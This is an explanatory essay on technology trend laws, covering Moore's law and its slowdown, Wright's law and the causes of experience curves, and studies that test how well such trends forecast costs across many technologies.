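Clock speed rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000, a doubling every 2.2 years. At that rate, it would have reached about 1,000 gigahertz by 2020. Clock speeds levelled off near 3.5 gigahertz in the 2000s, and the fastest desktop processors now peak at about 6 gigahertz. Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Additional cores speed up only work that a program can divide between them.

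Improvement in computers' energy efficiency slowed but did not stop. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey found that the number of calculations a computer could do per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.6 years between 1946 and 2009. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger later put the doubling time since 2000 at more than two and a half years for computers running at full load.

By Moore's figures, the average price of a transistor fell from about a dollar in 1968 to 0.2 millionths of a dollar in 2002, halving about every year and a half. More recent costs are harder to establish because manufacturers keep them private.

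Even Intel's leaders gave very different figures for performance. Moore's 2003 chart showed it rising by a factor of 100,000 to a million since the company's first microprocessor in 1971. In 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said performance had risen by a factor of 3,500 and energy efficiency by a factor of 90,000 (Fortune, 2015). Performance did not fall between 2003 and 2015, so the two men must have been measuring different things. Krzanich's performance figure is close to the growth in clock speed alone.

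Density is still rising, but much more slowly than it used to. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its "2-nanometre" process in the last quarter of 2025. TSMC says a typical chip fits about 15 percent more transistors into the same area than with the improved "3-nanometre" process of two years earlier. At that pace, density would take about ten years to double. In 2025 TSMC announced a successor for 2028 with a gain of just over 20 percent in logic circuits, which is no faster a pace. The 2-nanometre process also uses 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed, so efficiency is now improving faster than density.

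The names of these processes suggest much faster progress. If 3 and 2 nanometres were the sizes of real features, the step between them would multiply density by (3/2)², or 2.25. Names once corresponded roughly to a length on the chip, but they had begun to drift by the 90-nanometre generation, whose gates were 50 to 70 nanometres long. In the industry's 2021 roadmap, a "3-nanometre" process has gates spaced 48 nanometres apart and wires 24 nanometres apart. The number is now a marketing label for a generation, so a trend fitted to it does not measure progress in density.

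### Roadmaps and rising effort

Moore described the law as partly a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1997 Scientific American interview (*Gordon E. Moore*). Companies knew they had to keep pace with it to compete, so they spent what it took. Chipmakers also had to coordinate with suppliers, because they cannot shrink transistors unless other companies have the lenses, chemicals and machines ready at the right time. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020), Moore and his closest associates promoted the law for this reason and set up the national and later international roadmaps that gave suppliers target dates.

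The roadmap's target even produced an upward break. Chipmakers introduced a new generation about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s, and the roadmap adopted that interval as its goal. Once everyone knew the schedule, companies tried to beat it, and the interval fell to two years. *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* (Bohr, 2007) describes the same change of pace.

Competition had a similar effect before the roadmaps existed. Mollick gives the example of the 64K memory chip around 1980. American companies tried to prepare for the following generation at the same time and ran late. He argues that in earlier years this would have delayed the whole generation. But Japanese companies simply improved their previous design, reached the market almost two years ahead of most American rivals and took most of the sales.

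Self-fulfilment cannot fully explain Moore's law. It cannot account for the first ten years, since Moore doubted that anyone in 1975 was planning a business around his forecasts. It also cannot explain why clock speeds stalled, even though the same companies wanted faster clocks just as badly and had the same money and engineers. A shared target can determine how quickly an industry makes the improvements that physics allows, but not which improvements are possible.

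Each improvement also took more work than the last. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, and assumed that transistor counts grew a constant 35 percent a year. On these figures, each researcher's output halved about every ten years. The exact multiple depends on which companies' research they included. If growth had slowed by the end of the period they studied, productivity fell more steeply than they estimated.

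Equipment costs also rose. Moore recalled that a typical chipmaking machine cost $12,000 in 1968, and he expected the price to reach $12 million by about 1997. He thought that money, rather than physics, would come to determine the pace of progress.

Moore's law looked stable over time for decades, even though each doubling of transistor density took steadily more research. Rapidly growing sales paid for the extra research.

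### Predictions of the end

People have forecast limits to chip progress since before the law had a name, and Moore made several of these forecasts himself.

| Date | Expected limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| About 1960 | Engineers at Western Electric thought a transistor might eventually cost 60 cents to make | Average price of 0.00002 cents by 2002 |
| About 1968 | Moore thought insulating layers under 100 nanometres would be too uneven | 1.2 nanometres by the mid-2000s |
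| Around 1980 | Many chipmakers expected printing circuits with light to be obsolete by the mid-1980s | Still the standard method |
| 1995 | Moore saw no way for conventional optics to go below 180 nanometres | 90-nanometre generation in production by 2003 |
| 2003 | Moore suspected that voltage could not fall much below 1 volt | Roughly right |
| 2015 | Moore gave the law possibly another five years | Roughly right for density |

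The 2015 forecast comes from CIO's *Gordon Moore is still amazed at how Moore's Law shaped the tech industry*, and most of the others come from Moore's talks. He had also once thought that light could not print lines finer than 1 micron, and later that the limit was a quarter of a micron. By 2003 engineers were printing lines a quarter as wide as the wavelength of the light they used.

Most of the failed forecasts concerned one way of making a chip, and engineers found another way. The voltage limit, however, follows from how heat affects electrons in any transistor of this type. Dennard and colleagues pointed it out in 1974, about 30 years before it took effect. The two kinds of limit are easier to tell apart in hindsight. The wavelength of light also looked like a limit set by physics, but it turned out to limit only the simplest kind of printing. Engineers knew about the leakage problem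 well in advance, as the forum comment *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* points out, but they could not tell whether someone would find a way around it.

A long run of false alarms was also poor evidence that the law would continue. By 2005, predictions of its end had been wrong for 40 years, and Moore said he could see "four generations" ahead, further than ever before, though he added that he could see only a decade or so. The two-year pace had begun to fail within about that time.

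### Whether the law is dead

In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, declared Moore's law dead. Days later Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, said it was alive and well. Both had commercial motives, as Huang was defending the price of new graphics cards and Gelsinger was trying to win customers for Intel's factories. They also used different measures. Huang meant getting twice the performance for the same money every year and a half. Gelsinger meant the number of transistors in a package, which can hold several chips, and he hoped to reach a trillion by 2030. At the end of 2023 Gelsinger conceded that the doubling time was now closer to three years.

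Fortune (2024) agreed with Huang that transistor counts no longer double every two years, but argued that this hardly matters because better software and chips designed for a single purpose, such as AI, continue to make computers more useful. These improvements are a good reason not to expect computing to stall, but they don't show that Moore's law still holds, because the law is about transistor counts.

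The best evidence that Moore's law has survived comes from counting all the transistors in a processor package. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Doubling that count every two years gives 218 billion for 2024, about 5 percent more than the 208 billion in Nvidia's Blackwell processor, which was announced that year.

Blackwell, however, consists of two chips joined together, each about as large as a factory can print. Chips have also grown since 1971, from 12 square millimetres for Intel's first microprocessor to 814 for Nvidia's H100 of 2022, which holds 80 billion transistors. Between those two chips, the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 2.7 years.

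Manufacturers can keep raising the number of transistors per package for some time by joining more chips. But a second chip uses as much silicon as the first, so it does little to make each transistor cheaper. Cheap components were the point of Moore's 1965 article, and Intel's *Press Kit* still defines the law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". A package with twice the transistors at nearly twice the price does not meet that definition.

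## Experience curves: Wright's law and what causes it

The price of a transistor fell steadily both over time and as the total number ever made grew. Wright's law describes the second pattern. It holds that each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost of making another falls by the same percentage. The distinction matters for policy because governments often subsidise young industries on the theory that extra production will make their products cheap. That works only if production causes the fall in cost, and a good fit to Wright's law does not prove that it does.

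### From one aircraft factory to whole industries

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright published a study of aircraft costs. He proposed that the cost of building a given model in a given factory falls as a power of the number built so far:

cost = a · x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative output, a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how fast cost falls. Doubling x multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so the cost learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). Wright's figure was about 20 percent, so b ≈ 0.32. If the first aircraft costs $1 million, the second costs $800,000, the fourth $640,000 and the eighth $512,000. After ten doublings, the cost is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, of the original.

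Cumulative output doubles quickly at first and then more slowly. A factory that makes 100 aircraft a year completes six doublings in its first year, but needs ten years to go from 1,000 aircraft to 2,000. Costs can keep falling at a steady rate each year only if annual output keeps growing.

Wright later ran American aircraft production during the Second World War. He is said to have used his own law to forecast costs, and government negotiators often used it when bargaining with aircraft makers (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020, *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*).

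The Boston Consulting Group, a strategy consultancy, later extended the law to a product's total cost, including research, marketing and overheads, and to whole industries as well as single companies. This made the law more widely useful but harder to interpret. In one factory, costs may fall because workers get faster at a job they repeat. Across an industry, they may also fall because companies build larger factories, find cheaper materials or invent better designs.

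Cost learning rates vary widely across products. The table covers six of the 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, with percentages calculated from the paper's fitted exponents and growth rates.

| Product | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative output | Average fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 44% | 39% |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 38% | 36% |
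| Solar modules | 23% | 11% |
| Beer | 15% | 4% |
| Aluminium | 13% | 2% |
| Wind turbines | 5% | 4% |

Beer and wind turbines became cheaper at about the same annual rate, but cumulative output of wind turbines grew much faster, so their cost fell less with each doubling. The range in the table probably understates how often experience fails to cut costs, because the researchers took their data mostly from published experience curves and kept only products that had improved significantly. They also think Wright's 20 percent became the standard figure partly because of which early examples people happened to study.

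### Why the two laws are hard to tell apart

In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that if cumulative output grows at a steady percentage rate and cost falls at a steady percentage rate, Wright's law follows automatically. The exponent b is the rate at which the logarithm of cost falls divided by the rate at which the logarithm of cumulative output grows. For transistors, these rates are 0.498 and 0.582 a year, which gives an exponent of 0.86. Fitting the exponent directly to the data gives 0.85.

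With a 20 percent cost learning rate and cumulative output growing 30 percent a year, Wright's law and the calendar law both predict that cost will fall about 8 percent a year, since 1.3^(−0.32) is 0.92. If growth drops to 15 percent, Wright's law predicts a fall of only about 4 percent a year, while the calendar law still predicts 8.

The error takes time to appear because cumulative output includes everything made in the past. Suppose annual output has grown 30 percent a year for a long time, and then growth drops to 15 percent. Cumulative output still grows by 27 percent in the first year, and Wright's law predicts that cost will fall by 7.3 percent, hardly less than before. By the tenth year, the predicted fall is 5 percent. Over the decade, cost drops to 55 percent of its starting level under Wright's law and to 43 percent under the calendar law.

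Ordinary fluctuations in production don't help much in separating the two laws either, because cumulative output grows much more steadily than annual output. When annual output grows about 10 percent a year with random fluctuations, growth in cumulative output fluctuates less than a quarter as much. For the chemical ethylene, growth in annual output typically differed from its average by about 5 percentage points, while growth in cumulative output differed by about half a point. Researchers need an industry whose output changed abruptly to tell the laws apart.

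### Lower prices also raise sales

Wright's law treats production as the cause of falling costs, but causation can also run the other way. When a product becomes cheaper, people buy more of it, and cumulative output rises. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warned that energy and climate models that rely on experience curves can be badly wrong for this reason.

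His argument works even for a product whose makers learn nothing from production:

1. Cost falls 5 percent a year for outside reasons, such as better materials from another industry.
2. Demand grows 10 percent a year by itself, for example because incomes rise.
3. Each 1 percent cut in price raises sales by 1 percent, so the falling cost adds another 5 percent a year.
4. Sales, and eventually cumulative output, therefore grow 15 percent a year.
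5. An analyst who fits Wright's law gets an exponent of 5/15, or 0.33, which is a cost learning rate of 21 percent.

This is almost exactly Wright's figure, yet a subsidy that doubled production would not reduce cost at all.

In general, let h be the annual fall in cost from outside causes, d the growth in demand that would happen anyway, e the percentage rise in sales for each 1 percent cut in price, and b the true effect of experience. The fitted exponent is then

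(h + b·d) / (d + e·h)

The fitted exponent equals b when h is zero. With the numbers above and a true exponent of 0.2, it is 0.47. The analyst would report a cost learning rate of 28 percent instead of the true 13 percent, and a government relying on that estimate would expect twice the benefit it would get.

An analyst can try to remove the outside causes by adding a time trend to the fit, but the result is unreliable when output grows steadily. Lafond and colleagues report that adding a trend changed some of the exponents fitted to Nordhaus's data more than tenfold.

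Wright's law can give absurd results, as it does for milk. In the collection of 51 products, the measure used for milk improved by 2 percent a year while cumulative output grew by only 0.7 percent. Attributing all of the improvement to experience, as Wright's law does, implies that the next doubling of cumulative output, which would take about a century, will cut cost by 83 percent. Dairy farming surely improved mostly for reasons unrelated to how much milk farmers had already produced.

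### Scale, research and machinery

Solar modules have the best-known experience curve. By the early 2000s their cost had fallen nearly a hundredfold since the 1950s. The most important causes between 1975 and 2001 were larger factories, more efficient modules and cheaper silicon, and learning from production only weakly explains changes in any of the three. University and government research programmes, which had no large-scale production to learn from, produced 10 of the 16 breakthroughs in cell efficiency (Nemet 2012, *Solar Photovoltaics*). Almost all of the twenty most important improvements came between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, mostly in the United States, where more than a billion dollars went into solar research.

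Production still mattered. Companies build larger factories when they expect to sell more panels, and larger factories have been a major source of savings since 2001. Policies that created a market for solar panels therefore caused a large share of the cost decline, even if factory workers learned little. Expected sales also give companies a reason to pay for research. In the chemical industry, costs followed cumulative output most closely for products where companies had run specific research projects on the manufacturing process.

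If so, cumulative output is a proxy for several kinds of effort that usually grow along with it. Wright's law can forecast well for decades and still fail when one of these kinds of effort stops growing, for example when factories reach the largest efficient size.

The Liberty ships are another case where researchers at first gave experience too much credit. American shipyards built these cargo ships in large numbers during the Second World War, and the labour needed for each one fell steeply. In 1965 Leonard Rapping attributed the fall to learning by workers and managers. In 2001 Peter Thompson collected better data on the yards' machinery and equipment, and found that Rapping had greatly overestimated learning and that labour productivity had risen mostly because the yards had installed more capital.

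Levitt, List and Syverson found direct evidence for learning in a car assembly plant. The business school Chicago Booth reports that average defects per car fell by more than 80 percent in the first eight weeks. New research or a larger factory is unlikely to have caused such a quick drop. First-shift defects fell only another 10 percent in the rest of the study. A second shift, whose workers had watched the first for a week, started without the first shift's high initial defect rate, so the knowledge had evidently spread beyond the workers who first acquired it. Learning by doing is clearly real, but most of the gain in this plant came within two months, while industry experience curves run for decades.

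### War production as an experiment

American military production in the Second World War came close to the experiment researchers need. The armed forces ordered what they needed for battle, largely regardless of price, so lower costs had little effect on demand. As a War Department review board put it in 1943, "the criterion is not low costs but victory." Output also rose abruptly, levelled off and then fell, so researchers can partly separate the effect of cumulative output from that of time.

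Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, went into production in May 1943. Output peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling. The current rate of production therefore can't have been the main cause of the fall in labour per car, but either accumulated experience or time alone could explain it.

To measure both, Lafond and colleagues fitted a version of Wright's law with an added time trend:

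monthly change in log cost = −h − b · (monthly change in log cumulative output)

The constant h measures the improvement that would have happened without any more production, and b measures the effect of experience. They applied this approach to three datasets. The first gave labour hours per unit for ships, aircraft and vehicles, and included previously unpublished records from Ford's archive. The second came from a formerly secret handbook in the US National Archives and gave the unit costs of 523 products at two dates. The third consisted of price indices for War Department contracts.

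| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative output | Share of total fall credited to time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 indices | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues attribute the rest of each fall to experience, and conclude that experience and time mattered about equally. When they left out the time trend, one version of their fit to the labour data gave a cost learning rate of 20 percent, the same as Wright's. His figure therefore probably includes a good deal of improvement that more production would not have caused.

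Experience has the strongest support in the labour data, and the estimate for contract prices is much weaker. Lafond and colleagues left out the branch that bought clothing and other ordinary goods because its prices had risen, and when they gave each remaining branch its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared. They also had to guess how much each manufacturer had produced before the war. For the P-61 fighter, they treated the 680 aircraft built during the war as if 136 had been built before it, using the ratio of prewar to wartime production for all American aircraft. Other plausible guesses often increased the share credited to time, but not beyond about 70 percent.

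The study also cannot identify what "experience" consists of. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly data on research spending for each product, and military research grew very fast during the war. Pressure to meet orders may also have raised productivity, since war plants short of capacity improved their methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism. But most contracts let the government recover excess profits, which gave companies less reason to cut costs than they have in peacetime. Wartime manufacturers also mostly made fixed designs, whereas makers of solar panels or chips keep changing theirs.

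If time and experience contribute equally to the fall in cost, the forecast lies between those of the two laws. In the earlier example, cost was falling 8 percent a year while cumulative output grew 30 percent. If that growth dropped to 15 percent, the annual fall in cost would be about 6 percent with an even split, compared with 4 percent under Wright's law and 8 percent under the calendar law. The right split for a particular product could be very different, because the effect of experience varied greatly within the wartime data.

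### Costs that stopped falling

In the United States, the total cost of generating a kilowatt-hour from coal fell 90 percent after inflation between 1902 and 1970, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*. More than half of the saving came from turning more of the coal's energy into electricity, and another quarter from running plants more of the time. By 2006 the cost had risen 57 percent from its 1970 level, despite 36 more years of industry experience.

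Most of the increase came from construction. The cost of building a plant, per unit of capacity, fell by about 80 percent between 1908 and 1970, then doubled by 1987. New pollution rules were one reason, but sulphur scrubbers added only about 15 percent to the cost of a plant and cooling towers about 6 percent. Construction also took longer and became less productive, and new plants became smaller. Researchers still only partly understand the reversal.

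Some of this was a change in the product rather than a loss of skill, since a plant with scrubbers does something older plants did not. The Ford Model T followed Wright's law closely for as long as Ford made it, and then Ford replaced it with better cars that cost more. An experience curve applies to a product with fixed requirements, and it can jump when buyers or regulators demand something new.

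The price of coal itself has never followed an experience curve. It has fluctuated for about 130 years with no long-run trend up or down, and statistical tests cannot distinguish it from a random walk. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity* attributes this to commodity trading. If everyone could see that coal would be much cheaper in ten years, traders would act on the forecast now and the predictable fall would disappear. People cannot trade future manufacturing knowledge in this way.

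The difference limits how far the cost of coal power can fall. The average efficiency of American plants has stayed at 32 to 34 percent since about 1960. Raising it from 33 to 43 percent would cut the fuel bill by 23 percent, whereas the industry's first 80 years brought a tenfold improvement. However cheap the plants become, electricity cannot cost less than the fuel. When any product combines an improving technology with an input that does not improve, that input makes up more of the total cost as the technology gets cheaper, and the experience curve flattens.

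Nuclear power is the usual example of costs that rise with experience. A speaker at a National Academies meeting named American and French reactors, along with the Lockheed TriStar airliner, as cases of "negative learning". In these cases, b in Wright's formula is negative, so each doubling of output makes the next unit more expensive. A reactor subsidy based on an assumed 20 percent learning rate would have been a poor investment.

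### Solar and battery prices

Most industry experience curves use prices, because companies keep their costs private. Prices follow costs over long periods, but they can diverge for years. Solar cells became more expensive in 2005 and 2006, when silicon was scarce, even though the industry was growing fast. Yu, van Sark and Alsema (2011), in *Unraveling the photovoltaic technology learning curve by incorporation of input price changes*, noted that module prices had at times stopped falling while cumulative capacity kept growing. Module prices rose again in 2021 and 2022.

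In 2026 solar prices diverged from production costs in both directions. The median price of modules imported into the United States rose more than 40 percent after new tariffs (Casey, 2026, *Price of US solar module imports up more than 40%*). Daqo, which makes the purified silicon for solar cells, was selling it for less than it cost to produce (Norman, 2026, *Daqo New Energy narrows Q2 losses, resumes sales below cost*). An analyst who fitted Wright's law to the American prices would wrongly conclude that modules were becoming more expensive to make as the industry gained experience, while one who used Daqo's prices would underestimate its cost of making silicon.

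Battery prices are also an imperfect measure of production costs. The research firm BloombergNEF, which has tracked lithium-ion battery pack prices since 2010, found that the average fell from $139 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2023 to $115 in 2024 and a record low of $108 in 2025. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributed the last drop partly to a cheaper battery chemistry and partly to excess factory capacity and intense competition. Excess capacity can lower prices by squeezing profits, without making batteries cheaper to produce.

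In 2026 the average pack price rose 5 percent to $117, the second annual increase in the series, after 2022. (The new survey puts 2025 at $111 rather than $108, probably to adjust for inflation.) EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) reports that packs were still 92 percent cheaper than in 2010 after inflation. That implies an average fall of about 16 percent a year up to 2025. Another such fall would have brought the price to about $94, so the actual price was a quarter above the trend.

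Wright's law did no better than the calendar law, because demand for grid-storage batteries soared in 2026. Production kept adding to experience, but the extra demand pushed prices up. Pack prices rose 23 percent for stationary storage and only 2 percent for electric vehicles. Trade policy also affected prices. According to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026), North American buyers paid $145 per kWh and Chinese buyers $88, a gap due to tariffs, taxes and the cost of building domestic supply chains. Of these, only the cost of building supply chains has much to do with manufacturing experience.

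One bad year is weak evidence of a lasting break. Solar prices have typically deviated from their average rate of decline by about 15 percent a year, and battery prices resumed their fall after 2022. BloombergNEF expects them to fall again in 2027. IT之家's *BNEF：2026年全球电池价格多年来首次上涨，行业走向成熟* (2026) quotes BloombergNEF's head of battery supply chain research as saying that supply, demand and policy can move prices in the short run but usually do not change the trend over five to ten years.

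## How often trends break across many technologies

Battery prices rose above their trend in 2026, but one technology's record is usually too short to show whether such a rise is a break. Researchers have therefore pooled records from dozens of technologies and tested how well past trends would have predicted later costs. Their results are the closest available substitute for a base rate for technology laws, although they measure the size of forecast errors rather than the number of breaks.

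### Forecasting from the past, 8,212 times

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 series of yearly costs or prices, for products as different as transistors, beer and polystyrene. They kept 53 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity.

For each technology, "How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" went back to every possible past year, estimated the trend from the five latest yearly changes in cost, and forecast the cost in every later year on record. This produced 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less. Five years is a very short window, but it left more of each record for testing.

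As the first section explained, their model is a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is its average yearly change (negative when cost falls), and n is the year's random shock, with standard deviation K. Because the shocks are permanent, the forecast starts from the latest cost rather than from a fitted trend line, and continues at the average rate of the past few years.

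### How forecast errors grow

Suppose a forecaster has m yearly changes to learn from and looks τ years ahead. Each future shock adds K² to the variance of the error, which comes to K²τ over the whole period. The forecaster has also misjudged the slope, by an amount with variance K²/m, and the effect of that mistake grows with every year of the forecast. It adds K²τ²/m. The total variance is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

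When the forecast horizon τ equals the span of the past data m, future shocks and the misjudged slope contribute equally to the forecast error. At longer horizons, most of the error comes from the slope.

For example, take a technology whose log cost has fallen by 0.10 a year, or roughly 10 percent, with K = 0.15. These are close to the figures for solar modules. With 15 years of data, a ten-year forecast works out as follows:

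1. The median forecast is e^(−0.10 × 10), or 37 percent of today's cost.
2. The variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/15) = 0.375, so the standard deviation is 0.61.
3. Since e^0.61 is about 1.8, one standard deviation is a factor of 1.8 either way. The cost has about a two-thirds chance of ending up between 20 and 68 percent of today's.
4. For the cost not to fall at all, the error must be at least 1.0, which is 1.63 standard deviations. The chance of that is about 5 percent.

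The actual mean squared error was about twice what this formula predicts. Shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction, so Farmer and Lafond let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change. A θ of 0.63 matched the errors well at almost every horizon up to 20 years. In the example, this value widens one standard deviation to a factor of 2.3 and raises the chance of no fall to about 11 percent.

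However, Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it matched the observed errors. When they estimated θ from the individual series, the average was about 0.25, and a model with that value predicted errors that were too small. They put little trust in the individual estimates because most of the series are short. Some of the excess error may also come from breaks in slope, which a higher θ would hide. They did not model breaks separately, but the pooled errors include any error that breaks caused.

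### Fast technologies are less predictable

Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. A straight-line fit across the 53 technologies gives shock size K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly fall in log cost), with an R² of 0.87. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship, but they suggest that investors may accept more risk in return for faster progress, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations.

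The table applies their corrected formula to six technologies, assuming 15 years of past data for each. The last column shows the typical error divided by the technology's average yearly progress.

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Typical error of a ten-year forecast | The same error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary aluminium | 2% | factor of 1.5 | about 20 |
| Wind turbines | 4% | factor of 1.3 | 7 |
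| Solar modules | 10% | factor of 2.3 | 8 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | factor of 8 | 5 |
| Transistors | 39% | factor of 3.7 | 3 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | factor of about 90 | 5 |

A ten-year forecast of the cost of DNA sequencing is nearly useless for predicting the price, but it may still predict when the cost will reach a given level to within about five years. For aluminium, the price forecast is fairly good, but the date when the price will reach a given target is almost impossible to predict.

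### Whether breaks ruin the forecasts

Several of the records contain clear breaks, but Farmer and Lafond concluded that breaks are not big or frequent enough to make forecasting useless. The best evidence for this comes from varying the window of past data used for each forecast. Errors shrank as the window grew from 4 years to 16, about as much as they should if each technology kept a constant slope. If slopes had changed often, older data would have misled the forecaster, and short windows would have done better. Fewer than a third of the technologies had records long enough to test a longer window.

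They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) ran an earlier hindcast on much of the same data in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They compared six laws on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. The laws predicted cost from time, cumulative production, annual production, or some combination of these. Wright's law did best, with the calendar law close behind. A law that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. A good fit with poor forecasts is the usual result when a formula has too many adjustable parameters for the data.

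Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. The growth in errors also accelerated as the forecast horizon lengthened, because the square root of the logarithmic error rose steadily, by about 2.5 percent a year. Using solar data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

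*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* reports a similar comparison on 51 products. Wright's law came out only slightly ahead, even though its forecasts used the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster would have.

Alberth reached a different conclusion in 2008. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* reports that he found experience curves vastly superior to a time trend. He also held back part of the data, but he forecast over one to six future doublings of cumulative production rather than over a number of years. The later tests cover more forecasts, so they are more informative about typical conditions, but they can't show which law would still hold after a sudden change in production. Nagy and colleagues say their database has too few such cases to tell the two laws apart.

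A single law can also give several forecasts. *The structure of technological learning* shows this for electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen. Even with the same assumed cost learning rate, the projected cost depends on whether costs for each design and region fall only with its own production or with total production.

### Experts against trend lines

The main alternative to extrapolation is to ask experts. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested both methods on six energy technologies. They compared actual costs in 2019 with experts' past forecasts and with trend forecasts made from the data available at various past dates. The trend forecasts had medians closer to the actual costs and ranges that contained those costs much more often. The experts had been overconfident, and their ranges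 for 2030 were again generally narrower than those of the models.

Both methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policy, markets and social pressure. That would be a shared upward break in slope. It is hard to allow for such a break by pooling technologies, because the pooled formula treats each technology's shocks as independent. If one policy change speeds up solar, wind and batteries together, a forecaster can be wrong about all of them in the same year.

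Six related technologies in one period are a small sample, as Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, points out in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an announcement from the Italian climate research centre CMCC. Still, the result shows that the slight over-optimism Farmer and Lafond found at long horizons is not a general rule.

Experts seem to do better on questions closer to what they know. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each unit must be customised. Researchers then convert the ratings into a range of cost learning rates, based on how similar technologies have behaved. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrating solar power, 83 to 100 percent of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs.

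### Scoring old predictions

Other researchers have scored predictions that a technology would exist by a certain date. The success rates they report vary greatly, and much of the variation comes from differences in how they scored the predictions.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. It counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30 percent of the predicted interval, so a 20-year forecast could be up to six years early or late and still count. About 38 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead were correct, compared with 14 percent of longer ones.

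Those figures come from a summary in Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). Their own test had a much better result. They collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about ground warfare technology in 2020. The sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions, and overall accuracy was "quite high".

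Kott and Perconti's rules were also much more generous than Fye and colleagues'. They counted a prediction as true if anyone in a technologically developed country had built and tested a working system by 2020, even if no army used it. Partly correct predictions earned partial credit. A technology that arrived 15 years early counted as a success, so their test can't detect upward breaks. Fye and colleagues would have counted it as a miss. Kott and Perconti also left out predictions too vague to assess, which is reasonable but excludes some of the worst forecasts.

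Albright reviewed predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000 and judged about 80 percent correct in computing and communications, but under half in every other field. Parente and Anderson-Parente checked 18 yes-or-no predictions about mental health care after 30 years and found 13 correct. Coin tosses would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

Albright's result fits the cost data on computing, where exponential trends lasted for decades. A forecaster in 1967 who assumed that chips would keep improving would have got a lot right. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* similarly suggests that forecasters might do better to watch which technologies are already improving fast. It found that *MIT Technology Review* had forecast breakthroughs poorly, and attributes this to an emphasis on new science.

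### Searching for sudden jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in progress instead of forecast errors. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, from bridge spans to chess programs. It measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a quantity stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention took it to 800 five years later, that would be 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years. The investigation found 88 jumps of at least ten years, in 20 of the trends. Fourteen of the jumps were longer than 100 years and clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

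The group picked trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and calls its figures a loose upper bound for technology in general. It counted only upward jumps, not slowdowns or dead ends.

Some of the largest jumps came from steady progress that had to cross a threshold before it counted. Ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919 because no aircraft could fly far enough, although aircraft had been getting faster for years. The first non-stop flight then crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the intercontinental missile of 1957 as a similar case. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. Someone could have predicted a jump in weapon delivery speed by following rocket speeds, though not from past delivery speeds alone.

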